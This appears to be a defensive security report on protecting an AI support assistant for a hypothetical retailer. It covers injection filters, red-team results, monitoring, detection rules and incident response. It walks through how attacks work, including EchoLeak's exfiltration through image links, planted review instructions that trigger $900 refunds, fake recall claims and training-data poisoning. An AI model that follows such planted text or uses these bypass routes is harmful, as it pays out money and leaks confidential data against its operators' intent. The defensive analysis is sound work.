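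A trained classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the assistant, that has learned from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. It scores each passage, and the software blocks any that score above a threshold the retailer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, described in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, is a commercial filter of this kind. Other classifiers use activity inside the main model instead of the text. OpenAI added these "activation classifiers" to GPT-5.6 to catch people who misuse the model for hacking, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

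A second language model can also act as a judge. Developers write the rules in ordinary language and give the judge the customer's request and the assistant's proposed action. The judge may flag a $900 refund for a $40 lamp, which no list of phrases would catch. However, planted text can also manipulate a judge that reads it, which is why Google keeps unfiltered web content away from the critic in Chrome.

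Output checks examine what the assistant is about to say or do. They can use any of these methods, or a few lines of ordinary code that compare a refund with the price in the order record. They only have to detect the result of an attack, not the attack itself, but they can miss a harmful reply that looks normal, such as one that wrongly tells a customer she has no right to a refund.

| Filter | Where the retailer puts it | Delay and cost |
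|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | On customers' messages, retrieved reviews and replies | Too little delay to notice, but staff must maintain the rules |
| Trained classifier | On each message and document before it enters the prompt | Usually a fraction of a second, plus the cost of running a small model |
| Judge | Between a proposed refund and the payment system | Another call to a language model, which may take a second or more |
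| Output check | Between the reply and the customer | Little computing if the check is simple, but the customer may have to wait for the whole reply instead of watching it appear |

The judge is the most expensive filter. If it uses the same model as the assistant and processes the whole prompt again for every complaint, the retailer pays for roughly twice as many input tokens. If the retailer calls the judge only when the assistant proposes a refund, and that happens for one complaint in ten, it pays for about 10% more input tokens.

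Companies often combine filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes "probes" that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. Some of Anthropic's products add a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. If each layer missed 10% of attacks, 1% would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% would if both missed the same attacks.

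### How EchoLeak got past several layers

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows how several layers of defense can fail together. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents, follow the instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then request the image automatically, sending the text to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

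Microsoft had three protections that could have prevented this attack. Its injection classifier let the email through because the attacker had worded it as advice to the employee, with no mention of an AI. An output check removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but some of these belonged to Microsoft services that would fetch content from elsewhere.

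Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The company said the flaw had not affected any customers. It did not explain in its advisory which layer it had changed.

The image-link filter is easier to repair than the email classifier, because nobody can list every way of wording an email. Programmers can find every way of writing an image link, or stop the assistant from displaying outside images at all. The retailer could also allow its assistant to link only to the retailer's returns page, a rule that would still apply when the classifier missed an attack.

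### What the 2026 tests found

In tests, attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated most published defences, so Anthropic warns against relying on fixed sets of known attacks. For its coding test, Anthropic used Shade, a tool that learns from its failures, made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios to plant an instruction that the model would follow. The table gives results for models that reasoned before answering, with and without the probes.

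| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The probes cut the success rate by about two-thirds for three of the models. But the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was much larger than any improvement from the probes, so a company that can choose its model may gain more from a better model than from a better filter. The probes hardly helped Mythos 5, and Shade broke more scenarios with them than without, though the numbers are small enough that the increase could be due to chance.

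Shade had also trained on these scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then reused the resulting attacks on the newer ones. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 might do better. In a separate test of models operating a computer through its screen, Shade's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 scenarios, with the probes on or off.

The best figure for filters comes from web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. That result is too weak to support the headline, because if attackers could break 2% of all such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no failures about 7% of the time. In the version of this test that Anthropic used for Opus 4.8, professional testers attacked 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training,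 according to VentureBeat.

Anthropic also reports results from a test that Gray Swan developed with several AI developers and two government bodies, one British and one American. They collected attacks in a public competition and chose 1,130 that worked on many models. The attacks cover 28 scenarios and are designed to make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards but ran the others through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards.

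Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the model that did best. The July card also came out before Anthropic had results from a live bug bounty, in which it pays outsiders to attack the latest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Without the extra safeguards, however, Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model tested.

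TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's own published results, about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. A model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks wrote all the direct attacks. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other content succeeded 3.77% of the time. TechRepublic points out that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

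Comparing OpenAI's percentages with Anthropic's is not a reliable way to rank the two companies' models, because even the order of OpenAI's own models depends on the test. Luna, another version of GPT-5.6, did slightly better than Sol on OpenAI's indirect attacks but much worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about academic studies, which use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. It concludes that current defences reduce the risk without solving the problem.

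### Why one attempt is not enough

The success rate for one attempt can make a system look much safer than it is, because attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

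Real attempts are not independent. For example, resending a message that a filter always blocks will never work. The formula therefore predicted more successes than the tests found. From a rate of 3.1% for one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicts about 38% after 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20%. In the coding test, Opus 5's average of 0.56% per attempt would give about 67% after 200 attempts, but Shade broke only 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about 33%. The successes cluster because some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard.

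The formula can also underestimate the danger, because an attacker who learns from failures may improve with each attempt. In either case, a single-attempt figure is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. VentureBeat reports results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards, so a buyer needs results for the setting in which the model will be used.

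The retailer's reviews make it easy to repeat an attack. A reviewer plants one sentence in a review of a lamp, and the assistant reads it every time somebody complains about that lamp. If there are 500 complaints and the sentence works 0.2% of the time, the attack succeeds once on average, even if the attempts aren't independent.

### What NIST's proof shows

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

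Vassilev's proof starts with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The operator has a policy that forbids some prompts. A "checker" is a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a longer one by putting a harmless sentence in front of an existing one.

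1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
3. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt *x*, the program outputs *x* and stops.
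4. This program is short. Only the number *n* inside it gets longer as *n* grows, and it takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. If *n* is a million, that is about 20 bits.
5. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is therefore shorter than *n* bits. If it ever output *x*, it would itself be a short program that outputs *x*, so the statement would be false, although the checker accepts only true statements.
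6. The program therefore never finds a proof. The statement is true for infinitely many prompts, but the checker cannot verify it for any of them.

The proof alone doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some hostile prompts "will evade any policy". The checker cannot verify a particular statement about the length of computer programs, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing how long a program must be to print it. For example, a filter that blocked every message would stop every attack, even though the theorem would still hold for its checker.

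Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false, so the checker's failure to verify it is not an error.

His practical argument is stronger. He points out that filters have to interpret language, which is often ambiguous. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and it may be impossible to tell which from the words. Even with a length limit, a prompt can be as long as a shelf of books, so nobody can test every possible prompt.

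NIST's recommendations depend more on this argument than on the theorem. If a company can never show that its filters are complete, one round of testing is not enough. NIST wants testers to search constantly for prompts that get through, and developers to update the filters against each one the testers find. It also wants companies to limit the damage from a successful attack and recover quickly.

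The proof doesn't show how often attacks succeed or how to find a prompt that works. It also doesn't show that a prompt can defeat every limit outside the model. Vassilev counts approval steps and safety interlocks as guardrails, but a program that rejects refunds above $50 only has to compare two numbers, not interpret the prompt.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make an impossibility argument that is closer to the retailer's problem. In their view, security depends on whether information is going somewhere appropriate in the circumstances. An attacker can invent circumstances that make a forbidden action seem appropriate, and a defender who tightens the rules in response will also block some legitimate actions.

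For example, a review might falsely claim that the manufacturer has recalled the lamp and that shops are giving full refunds. A filter that looks for commands would find none in this review. If the retailer tells the assistant to ignore all such claims, the assistant may also ignore a real recall. The assistant could look up recalls in a list that the retailer's staff maintain, but the retailer would need a similar source for every other fact that affects a refund.

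### What an imperfect filter is worth

Defenders reply that a filter doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. According to NIST, the aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Anthropic notes that real attackers seldom have the advantages it gives attackers in its tests, because they don't know exactly how a company has set up its system, and each extra attempt makes them more likely to be noticed.

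The coding results can illustrate how a filter affects an attacker's profit, although the retailer's assistant would have different rates. Without the probes, 0.56% of attempts succeed, so an attacker needs about 180 attempts on average to succeed once. With the probes on, the rate falls to 0.18% and he needs about 560. Suppose the retailer answers complaints only from customers with a paid order, so that each attempt costs the attacker $10. One success then costs him about $1,800 without the probes and $5,600 with them. If he could get a $3,000 refund, the fraud would be profitable only without the probes. If the retailer capped refunds at $100, he would lose money even without them.

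This reply is weaker when attempts are free, as with the planted review. It also depends on an attacker having to start again with each victim. Anthropic warns that one planted instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, and Vassilev says attackers soon use a weakness found in one company's system against others that share it. A popular filter could have the same problem, since an attacker who finds a wording that gets past it can try that wording on all its customers.

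A realistic trial would give a better measure of how much filters help. An independent group could set up copies of the retailer's assistant with filters, a strict refund cap, both, or neither. It would give paid attackers a fixed budget and several weeks to adapt, while real customers' complaints passed through the same systems. The researchers would measure how much each successful attack cost the attackers and how much money they took. They would also measure the delays the filters caused and how many honest customers they blocked.

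They should then update the filters against every attack they found and repeat the trial with new attackers. If each round of updates made a successful attack cost much more, that would support NIST's advice to keep searching and patching. If the cost stayed the same, the retailer would do better to spend the money on tighter limits.

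## Can monitoring reveal an attack on an AI system?

Some attacks will get past whatever filters and limits the retailer chooses. If a planted review makes the assistant pay a refund overnight, the SOC can discover this only from its records, and ordinary records contain little about it. The payment system logs a refund, the web server logs a visit, and the firewall logs a connection between two of the retailer's own machines, just as they would on a normal night.

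### What the SOC needs to record

David C advises companies to work out how an attacker might corrupt their system and what normal use looks like, then log enough to tell the two apart. For the retailer's assistant, the SOC needs to record:

- The full prompt and reply, since a planted instruction may be one ordinary sentence among thousands of words.
- The retrieved documents, as they were when the assistant read them. A reviewer can edit or delete a review afterwards.
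- The exact versions of the model and of the retailer's instructions. Otherwise an analyst can't tell whether strange refunds began with an attack or with last Tuesday's update.
- Every tool call with its inputs and result, including calls that failed.
- The customer on whose behalf the assistant acted. The assistant uses one account for all refunds, so the payment log shows the same account every time.

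Failed calls deserve particular attention. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so a SOC that investigates failed calls may catch the attack before it works. In Anthropic's coding test, each success against Opus 5 took hundreds of attempts, which would leave a lot of failures to notice.

However, many failed attacks produce no failed call, because a model that doesn't follow a planted instruction doesn't call the tool. An error appears only when the model follows the instruction and other software rejects the call, for instance because the refund is larger than the price of the order. A retailer with no limit on refunds would get no such warning, because the first call would succeed. The limits that supporters of the third view recommend therefore help detection as well. An attacker could also practise on his own copy of the public model that the retailer downloaded,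 without leaving any trace in the retailer's logs.

### One record and a rule for it

Suppose a customer complains to an AI assistant about a broken $40 lamp. The assistant fetches a review containing a planted instruction, then requests a $900 refund, which the refund system rejects. The table shows an invented record of this exchange. Its field names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry.

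| What it records | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | conv_8812 |
| Customer | Added by the retailer | C-20193 |
| Model version | `gen_ai.response.model` | complaints-assistant-v7 |
| Instruction version | Added by the retailer | 14 |
| Customer's message | `gen_ai.input.messages` | "My lamp arrived broken. Has this happened to other buyers?" |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Returns policy, order 4471, review 3305 |
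| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | issue_refund |
| Tool inputs | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Order 4471, $900 |
| Error | `error.type` | amount_above_price |
| Reply | `gen_ai.output.messages` | "I'm sorry, I couldn't process that refund." |

One rejected refund means little, because customers and models both make mistakes. A detection rule could look for a pattern:

*Raise an alert if, within 24 hours, the refund system rejects requests in three different customers' conversations because the amount is above the price, and the assistant had read the same customer-written document in all three. Show the analyst that document first.*

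The rule doesn't count rejections caused by an outage, and one stubborn customer can't trigger it alone. But it would raise some false alerts, because the assistant may fetch the same popular review for every complaint about the lamp. The SOC could compare the lamp's rejection rate with the rates for similar products. It would need another rule for a customer who attacks the assistant directly. Neither rule would catch an attacker who keeps the refund no higher than the product's price.

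### How MITRE ATLAS names the attack

When the alert proves real, the analyst needs a standard name for the attack. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue on which IBM would base its detection rules, gives each attack a code. The July 2026 release of *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or causing damage. Each tactic has techniques, the methods for achieving that aim, and some techniques have numbered subtypes.

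If the refund went through, recording the method and goal of the lamp attack would require three codes: AML.T0051.001 for indirect prompt injection, AML.T0053 for using an agent's tools, and AML.T0048.000 for financial harm.

MITRE also rates the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The higher ratings are "Demonstrated" and "Realized", and "Realized" is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. MITRE rates direct prompt injection as Realized but indirect prompt injection, which worries the retailer more, only as Demonstrated.

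The catalogue grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 a month later, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Many entries link to their equivalents in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue for ordinary attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version of ATT&CK also includes new AI-focused techniques.

A code doesn't include instructions for finding an attack. For ordinary company systems, ATT&CK provides 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics, which describe how to look for attacks in logs. The ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection describes the attack but contains no detection rule, so the retailer has to write its own. MITRE (2026) has developed scripts that imitate prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and plans to release them publicly, which may soon make such rules easier to test. The retailer's SOC could run a script and see whether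 an alert appears.

### A common format that leaves out the text

Without a common format, each AI product would name its records differently, and the SOC would need a separate version of every rule for each product. OpenTelemetry formed a group in April 2024 to standardise the records that generative AI systems produce. Each step, such as a model call or a tool call, produces a record called a span. A shared identifier links the spans of one task into a trace, so an analyst can follow the lamp complaint from the customer's message to the rejected refund. The table above combines several spans.

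The trace can break when an agent uses tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside services. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains that the agent and the tool's server used to produce separate, unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry has since defined a way to join them, but it works only if both sides pass the identifier along.

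OpenTelemetry gives the conventions the status "Development", so field names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Greptime thinks the main concepts are settled enough for companies to start building on them. It sells a database for such records, but the advice is reasonable for a company that is prepared to rename some fields later.

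A bigger problem for security is that a company can follow the conventions exactly and keep none of the text an analyst would need. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two fields for every model call, the type of operation and the provider. The prompt, the reply, the retrieved documents, and the inputs and results of tool calls are all "opt-in". The record of a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, so the retailer would have to save the review's wording separately. The fields listed for these steps also don't include the customer or the version of the instructions, so the retailer had to add both.

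Shinde's *Fortifying Generative AI Pipelines with End-to-End Security and Observability* recommends watching for unusual token use, delays and error rates. These might reveal an attempt at model extraction or an energy-latency attack, though the paper cites no test of how well they do so. These measurements are less promising for detecting prompt injection. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) argues that attacks through MCP mostly change the meaning of what passes between agent and tool, and leave the surrounding data unchanged. For example, a $40 refund and a $900 refund use the same tool and take about the same time.

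### Why most alerts would be false

Even if the SOC keeps all the text, it still has its usual problem that false alarms outnumber real alerts when attacks are rare. If ten of the assistant's million daily requests are attacks, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests raises about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real.

In general, if there are *A* attacks and *H* harmless requests, *d* is the share of attacks detected and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

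share of alerts that are real = *dA* / (*dA* + *fH*)

Catching all ten attacks would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, because the false-positive rate matters far more. For half the alerts to be real, false alerts must equal true ones, so *fH* = *dA*. The false-positive rate would then be *f* = 9 / 999,990, or about nine in a million, roughly 110 times lower than 0.1%.

If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, 1,009 alerts take 84 hours, which is a full day's work for more than ten people. Attackers can deliberately add to this load. ATLAS lists a technique in which they flood an agent with minor events that people then have to review, though MITRE rates it only as Feasible.

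The SOC can increase the share of alerts that are real by checking fewer requests. Suppose 5,000 of the million requests end in a rejected refund, and six of the ten attacks are among them. If the SOC ran the same detector only on these requests, it would get about five false alerts and catch about five attacks. About half the alerts would be real, but the SOC would miss about half the attacks. The false alert estimate is probably too low, because legitimate requests that end in a rejected refund may look more like attacks than other legitimate requests do.

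Grouping alerts by their shared cause also helps. If the assistant reads the planted review in 500 conversations, the SOC should get one alert about the review rather than one for each conversation.

### What the tests have measured

As with backdoor scanners, published tests of these detectors usually contain far more attacks than real traffic would. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes a language model agent that examines the logs of an AI system for energy forecasting. Its test covered 18 periods with an attack and 180 without. The agent caught 14 of the attacks and raised five false alerts, so about 74% of its alerts were correct. A simpler method, in which a language model read the logs once, caught 13 attacks but raised 16 false alerts.

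In the energy system, one period in eleven contained an attack. With the same error rates but only ten attacks in a million requests, as at the retailer, only about one alert in 3,600 would be real. The result is much better for the energy system, where five false alerts in 30 days are easy to check. A buyer can't tell much from a false-positive rate without knowing how many events the detector will examine each day.

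The same problem affects tests on ordinary security data. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) reports that two conventional models had false-positive rates of under 5% but missed more than three-quarters of the critical threats. The language model Gemma caught 74% of them but had a false-positive rate of 33%. Gemma's results imply that about 40% of the test cases were critical threats, which is very different from the share of attacks in the retailer's traffic.

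Some tests are too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. *AgentShield* (2026) describes a detector that uses traps to reveal when an attacker has taken control of an agent, much as a fake cloud key can reveal an intruder in a training system. Its developers checked for false alarms by running the 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks five times each, for a total of 485 runs. By their statistical method, even if 485 independent runs produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%, or almost 8,000 false alarms per million requests. Showing that the rate was below nine in a million would take about 427,000 runs without a false alarm.

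Traps and log-reading agents may still work in practice, but the retailer can't reliably estimate from tests like these how often a detector would raise false alerts on its own traffic. It should first run any detector on that traffic without acting on the alerts.

It is also unclear how many companies record enough to run such detectors. Greptime thinks most teams with live applications end up storing prompts and replies outside their main monitoring system, with a link in each record, but gives no count. It also quotes a survey by the software company Elastic, in which 85% of organisations used generative AI to help monitor their systems, but this figure does not measure how many record what their own AI applications do. OpenTelemetry leaves out the text by default, so a company that never changes the setting may have no prompts to examine after an attack.

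### The cost of keeping prompts

OpenTelemetry has good reasons for that default. It warns that prompts and replies are often large, are likely to contain personal data, and may be subject to regulation. A customer may tell the retailer's assistant about an illness to explain a late return. Copying that message into a log that every engineer can search creates a new privacy risk, and an attacker who steals the log gets every customer's complaints.

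The conventions describe three options: record no text, put the text in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a link in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the last for live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, because the company can then set separate rules for who may read the text. The retailer could let any analyst see that a refund failed, but require a reason before anyone opens the conversation. It could also delete the text after a few months and keep the rest of the record for longer. Deleting the text sooner protects customers better but makes a slow attack harder to trace.

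The amount of storage needed depends on how the retailer saves the text. If each request produces 20 kilobytes, a million requests a day take up 20 gigabytes, or about 7.3 terabytes a year. Agents can need much more storage, because each model call includes the conversation so far. If an agent makes ten calls and each adds 2 kilobytes, saving every prompt in full takes 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 kilobytes, although only 20 kilobytes are new. The retailer can avoid much of this repetition by saving each message and document once and referring to it afterwards.

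Keeping only a random sample of traces is a common way to save money, but it is riskier. With a 1% sample and ten attacks, a company has less than a 10% chance of keeping a record of even one. Cutting long messages short is also common and riskier, as it could remove the planted sentence if it comes at the end of a review. Masking card numbers and addresses is safer, because analysts rarely need them to recognise an attack.

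### What a customer of a hosted model can't see

The retailer runs its own model, so it can record everything that happens on its servers. If it rented a model through an online interface, it could still record the prompts, replies, retrieved documents and tool calls, because its own software handles all of them. A company that buys a finished assistant from a software supplier may get even fewer records, so it should ask before signing a contract which ones it can export.

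Only the provider can check the model's weights for tampering or examine activity inside the model, as some of OpenAI's classifiers do. Only the provider can compare traffic across customers, too. Anthropic could link 24,000 accounts to extraction campaigns because it saw all of them.

The model's identity can also be uncertain. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a customer requests and the model that replies, because a service may answer a request for a general name such as "gpt-4o" with a particular dated version. An alert when the second field changes would help an analyst explain a sudden change in behaviour. But the service supplies that name, and OpenTelemetry cautions that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one when requests pass through an intermediary. A customer's logs also would not have shown the thefts that HD Moore found at hosting companies, because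 the prompts leaked after leaving the customer's systems.

### A trial of AI-specific monitoring

Ordinary monitoring might catch many of these attacks without examining any prompts. For example, a simple fraud rule on the payment system would flag a $900 refund for a $40 lamp. A trial to show that AI telemetry is worth its cost would therefore have to use a SOC that already has good rules of this kind as its baseline.

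Three groups of analysts could watch the same live traffic for a month. The first group would see only ordinary logs, including payment records. The second would also see the AI records without their text, and the third would see everything. Hired attackers would mix about ten attacks a day into the real requests, using dummy refund accounts, and the analysts would not know when the attacks were coming. The attacks should include planted reviews, extraction attempts and a swapped model, and the attackers should know which rules the SOC uses.

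The researchers would record how many attacks each group found, how long it took to find them, how many false alerts it investigated and how much money the attackers would have obtained. A million requests a day would be enough to measure a false-positive rate of nine in a million. Someone would still have to check the alerts labeled false, since a few might be real attacks by people outside the study.

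The trial should also test whether analysts can understand what they find. *How to Secure AI and Find the Gaps in Your Security Operations* (Soldjalali, 2026) suggests giving an analyst one hour to reconstruct an attack from start to finish. The analyst may fail even with the necessary records. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents investigated ordinary break-ins with different sets of logs. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence for only 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the logs could have revealed, and their reports properly supported only 25.0%. People might do better or worse, but the trial should likewise separate evidence that nobody recorded from evidence that the analysts overlooked.

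If the group with full text found many more attacks for a similar number of false alerts, the retailer would have a good reason to keep prompts despite the privacy risk. If the fraud rules detected nearly as many attacks, the retailer could keep full records only for conversations in which the assistant tries to pay a refund.

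## How does responding to an AI incident differ?

When an alert at the retailer turns out to be real, the SOC contains the attack, removes its cause and restores the service. With conventional software, as Microsoft points out, responders can replay the attack to prove that a repair works. A single replay proves much less about a model, because its answers vary. How much the rest of the response differs depends on what the attacker altered.

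### Three incidents at the retailer

The Coalition for Secure AI's (CoSAI) *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts NIST's incident response guidance to AI. CoSAI is a project of the standards body OASIS Open. In the framework, the first steps depend on the kind of system. Responders disable an agent's tools, quarantine the sources of a system that retrieves documents, and reset the memory of one that keeps past conversations. The table applies this approach to three incidents.

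| | Stolen cloud credential | Poisoned fine-tuning set | Injected instruction that triggers refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Revoke the credential, isolate affected machines | Put an earlier model back in service, stop automatic retraining | Disable the refund tool, quarantine the document |
| Removing the cause | Delete what the intruder left, replace other exposed credentials | Delete the false examples and any later data that repeats them | Delete the document from the website, the document index and any memory |
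| Recovery | Rebuild machines from clean copies | Retrain from the last clean version and test the result | Tighten the refund limit, turn the tool back on, reclaim the money |
| Does rollback work? | Yes | Yes, to a version older than the poison | For the index, but probably not for the model |

Responding to the stolen credential takes almost no knowledge of AI. The SOC revokes it, checks the logs for everything the intruder did with it, and restores altered files from backups. However, if the credential could write to the training data or the model registry, somebody must also check the stored files against their recorded hashes. If the pipeline has already trained a model on an altered file, the retailer also has a poisoned model to deal with.

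For the poisoned dataset, suppose the retailer retrains its assistant on the first of each month. In late June, it discovers that 250 false tickets entered the training data in mid-March. The April, May and June versions were all trained on them. The retailer can return to the March version if it is still in the registry, although the assistant will lose three months of improvements. The retailer must also cancel the July retraining, or the pipeline will produce another poisoned model.

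### Why deleting the data is not enough

Deleting the false tickets protects the next model but doesn't fix the current one, because training has already changed its weights and it doesn't use the tickets when it answers. To see why the change is hard to undo, suppose a model has only one weight, which is the refund it suggests for a broken lamp. The weight starts at $40, and each ticket in training moves it a tenth of the way towards the refund in that ticket.

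1. A false ticket says $900. The weight rises by $86, to $126.
2. An honest ticket says $40. The weight falls by $8.60, to $117.40.
3. The team deletes the false ticket from the dataset. The weight is still $117.40.
4. An engineer subtracts the $86 that the false ticket added. The result is $31.40, which is too low because the honest ticket had already undone part of the change.
5. The team starts again from $40 and trains on the honest ticket alone. The weight stays at $40.

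With one weight, an engineer could calculate the right correction, $77.40. A real model can have billions of weights, and each training step depends on all the steps before it. Researchers are looking for shortcuts, called machine unlearning. A company that used one would still have to show that no hidden trigger had survived, possibly without knowing what the trigger was. More training on clean data is not a dependable remedy either, since it only slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

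The Coalition for Secure AI therefore tells companies to roll back to a secure version or retrain from a trusted one. This depends on knowing when the poisoned data arrived. The retailer's feedback loop makes that harder, because customers may have given high ratings to false answers from the April version, and the May version may have been trained on those conversations. Deleting the original 250 tickets would leave any such conversations in the training data. Under the framework, companies should track which user inputs enter their training data, and the retailer would need that record to find them.

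Its sample playbook for poisoned training data is much less helpful. It covers only scanning the dataset and having a person confirm the suspicious examples, so the retailer would have to write the steps for rollback and retraining itself.

### Cleaning up after an injected instruction

If an instruction planted in a review makes the assistant issue refunds, the SOC can disable the refund tool and leave the assistant answering questions. Returning to last month's model would probably not help, because the attack didn't change the weights and the older version may well follow the same instruction.

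The review may exist in several places. Many retrieval systems search an index that stores each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. If staff remove the review from the website but not from the index, the assistant can still retrieve it. Staff can remove it from the index with one deletion if the index records where each passage came from. When it doesn't, or when the attacker planted many reviews under different names, it is safer to rebuild the index from documents the retailer trusts, which is usually far cheaper than retraining a model.

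Restoring a backup doesn't recover the money, though, so the retailer has to reclaim each refund or accept the loss. It should also keep the affected conversations out of the fine-tuning data, or the next model may learn to issue such refunds even without planted text.

Checking the repair takes more work than for ordinary software. If the planted instruction used to succeed in 2% of attempts and the repair had no effect, the team would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed again. A few tests are enough for a program that rejects refunds above the order's price, which is a good reason to include that limit in the repair.

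The Coalition for Secure AI also has a playbook for prompt injection, with steps that depend on where the injected instruction came from. If the user typed it, the software suspends that user's session. If it came from a retrieved document, the software filters or removes the document. If it was in the agent's configuration, the agent goes offline. The steps for retrieved documents don't include disabling tools, although the framework recommends doing so elsewhere for agents. The retailer should add that step, because other planted reviews may still be in the index.

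Under the framework, responders should copy the evidence, including the model's weights and the state of the index, before they contain the incident. In its sample table of responsibilities, an AI engineer takes a model offline and the incident commander is accountable for the decision. IBM's proposal for an AI-SOC did not settle who has these responsibilities. The retailer would still need both people on call overnight.

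### What counts as an AI incident

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), written for security staff who don't know much about generative AI, includes criteria for telling an AI incident from an ordinary one, sorted by the layer of the AI system where the problem lies. A presentation by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the guide's warning that there were "no widely accepted definitions" of an AI incident. Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, a presentation on how Google responds to such incidents, distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, which concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. The planted review is both, because an outsider attacked the system by changing the model's output.

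On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA offered a different test in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. The examples in the table come from that document and a summary by National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Give agents only the access they need, and rehearse incidents |
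| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Keep agents away from the logs that record them |
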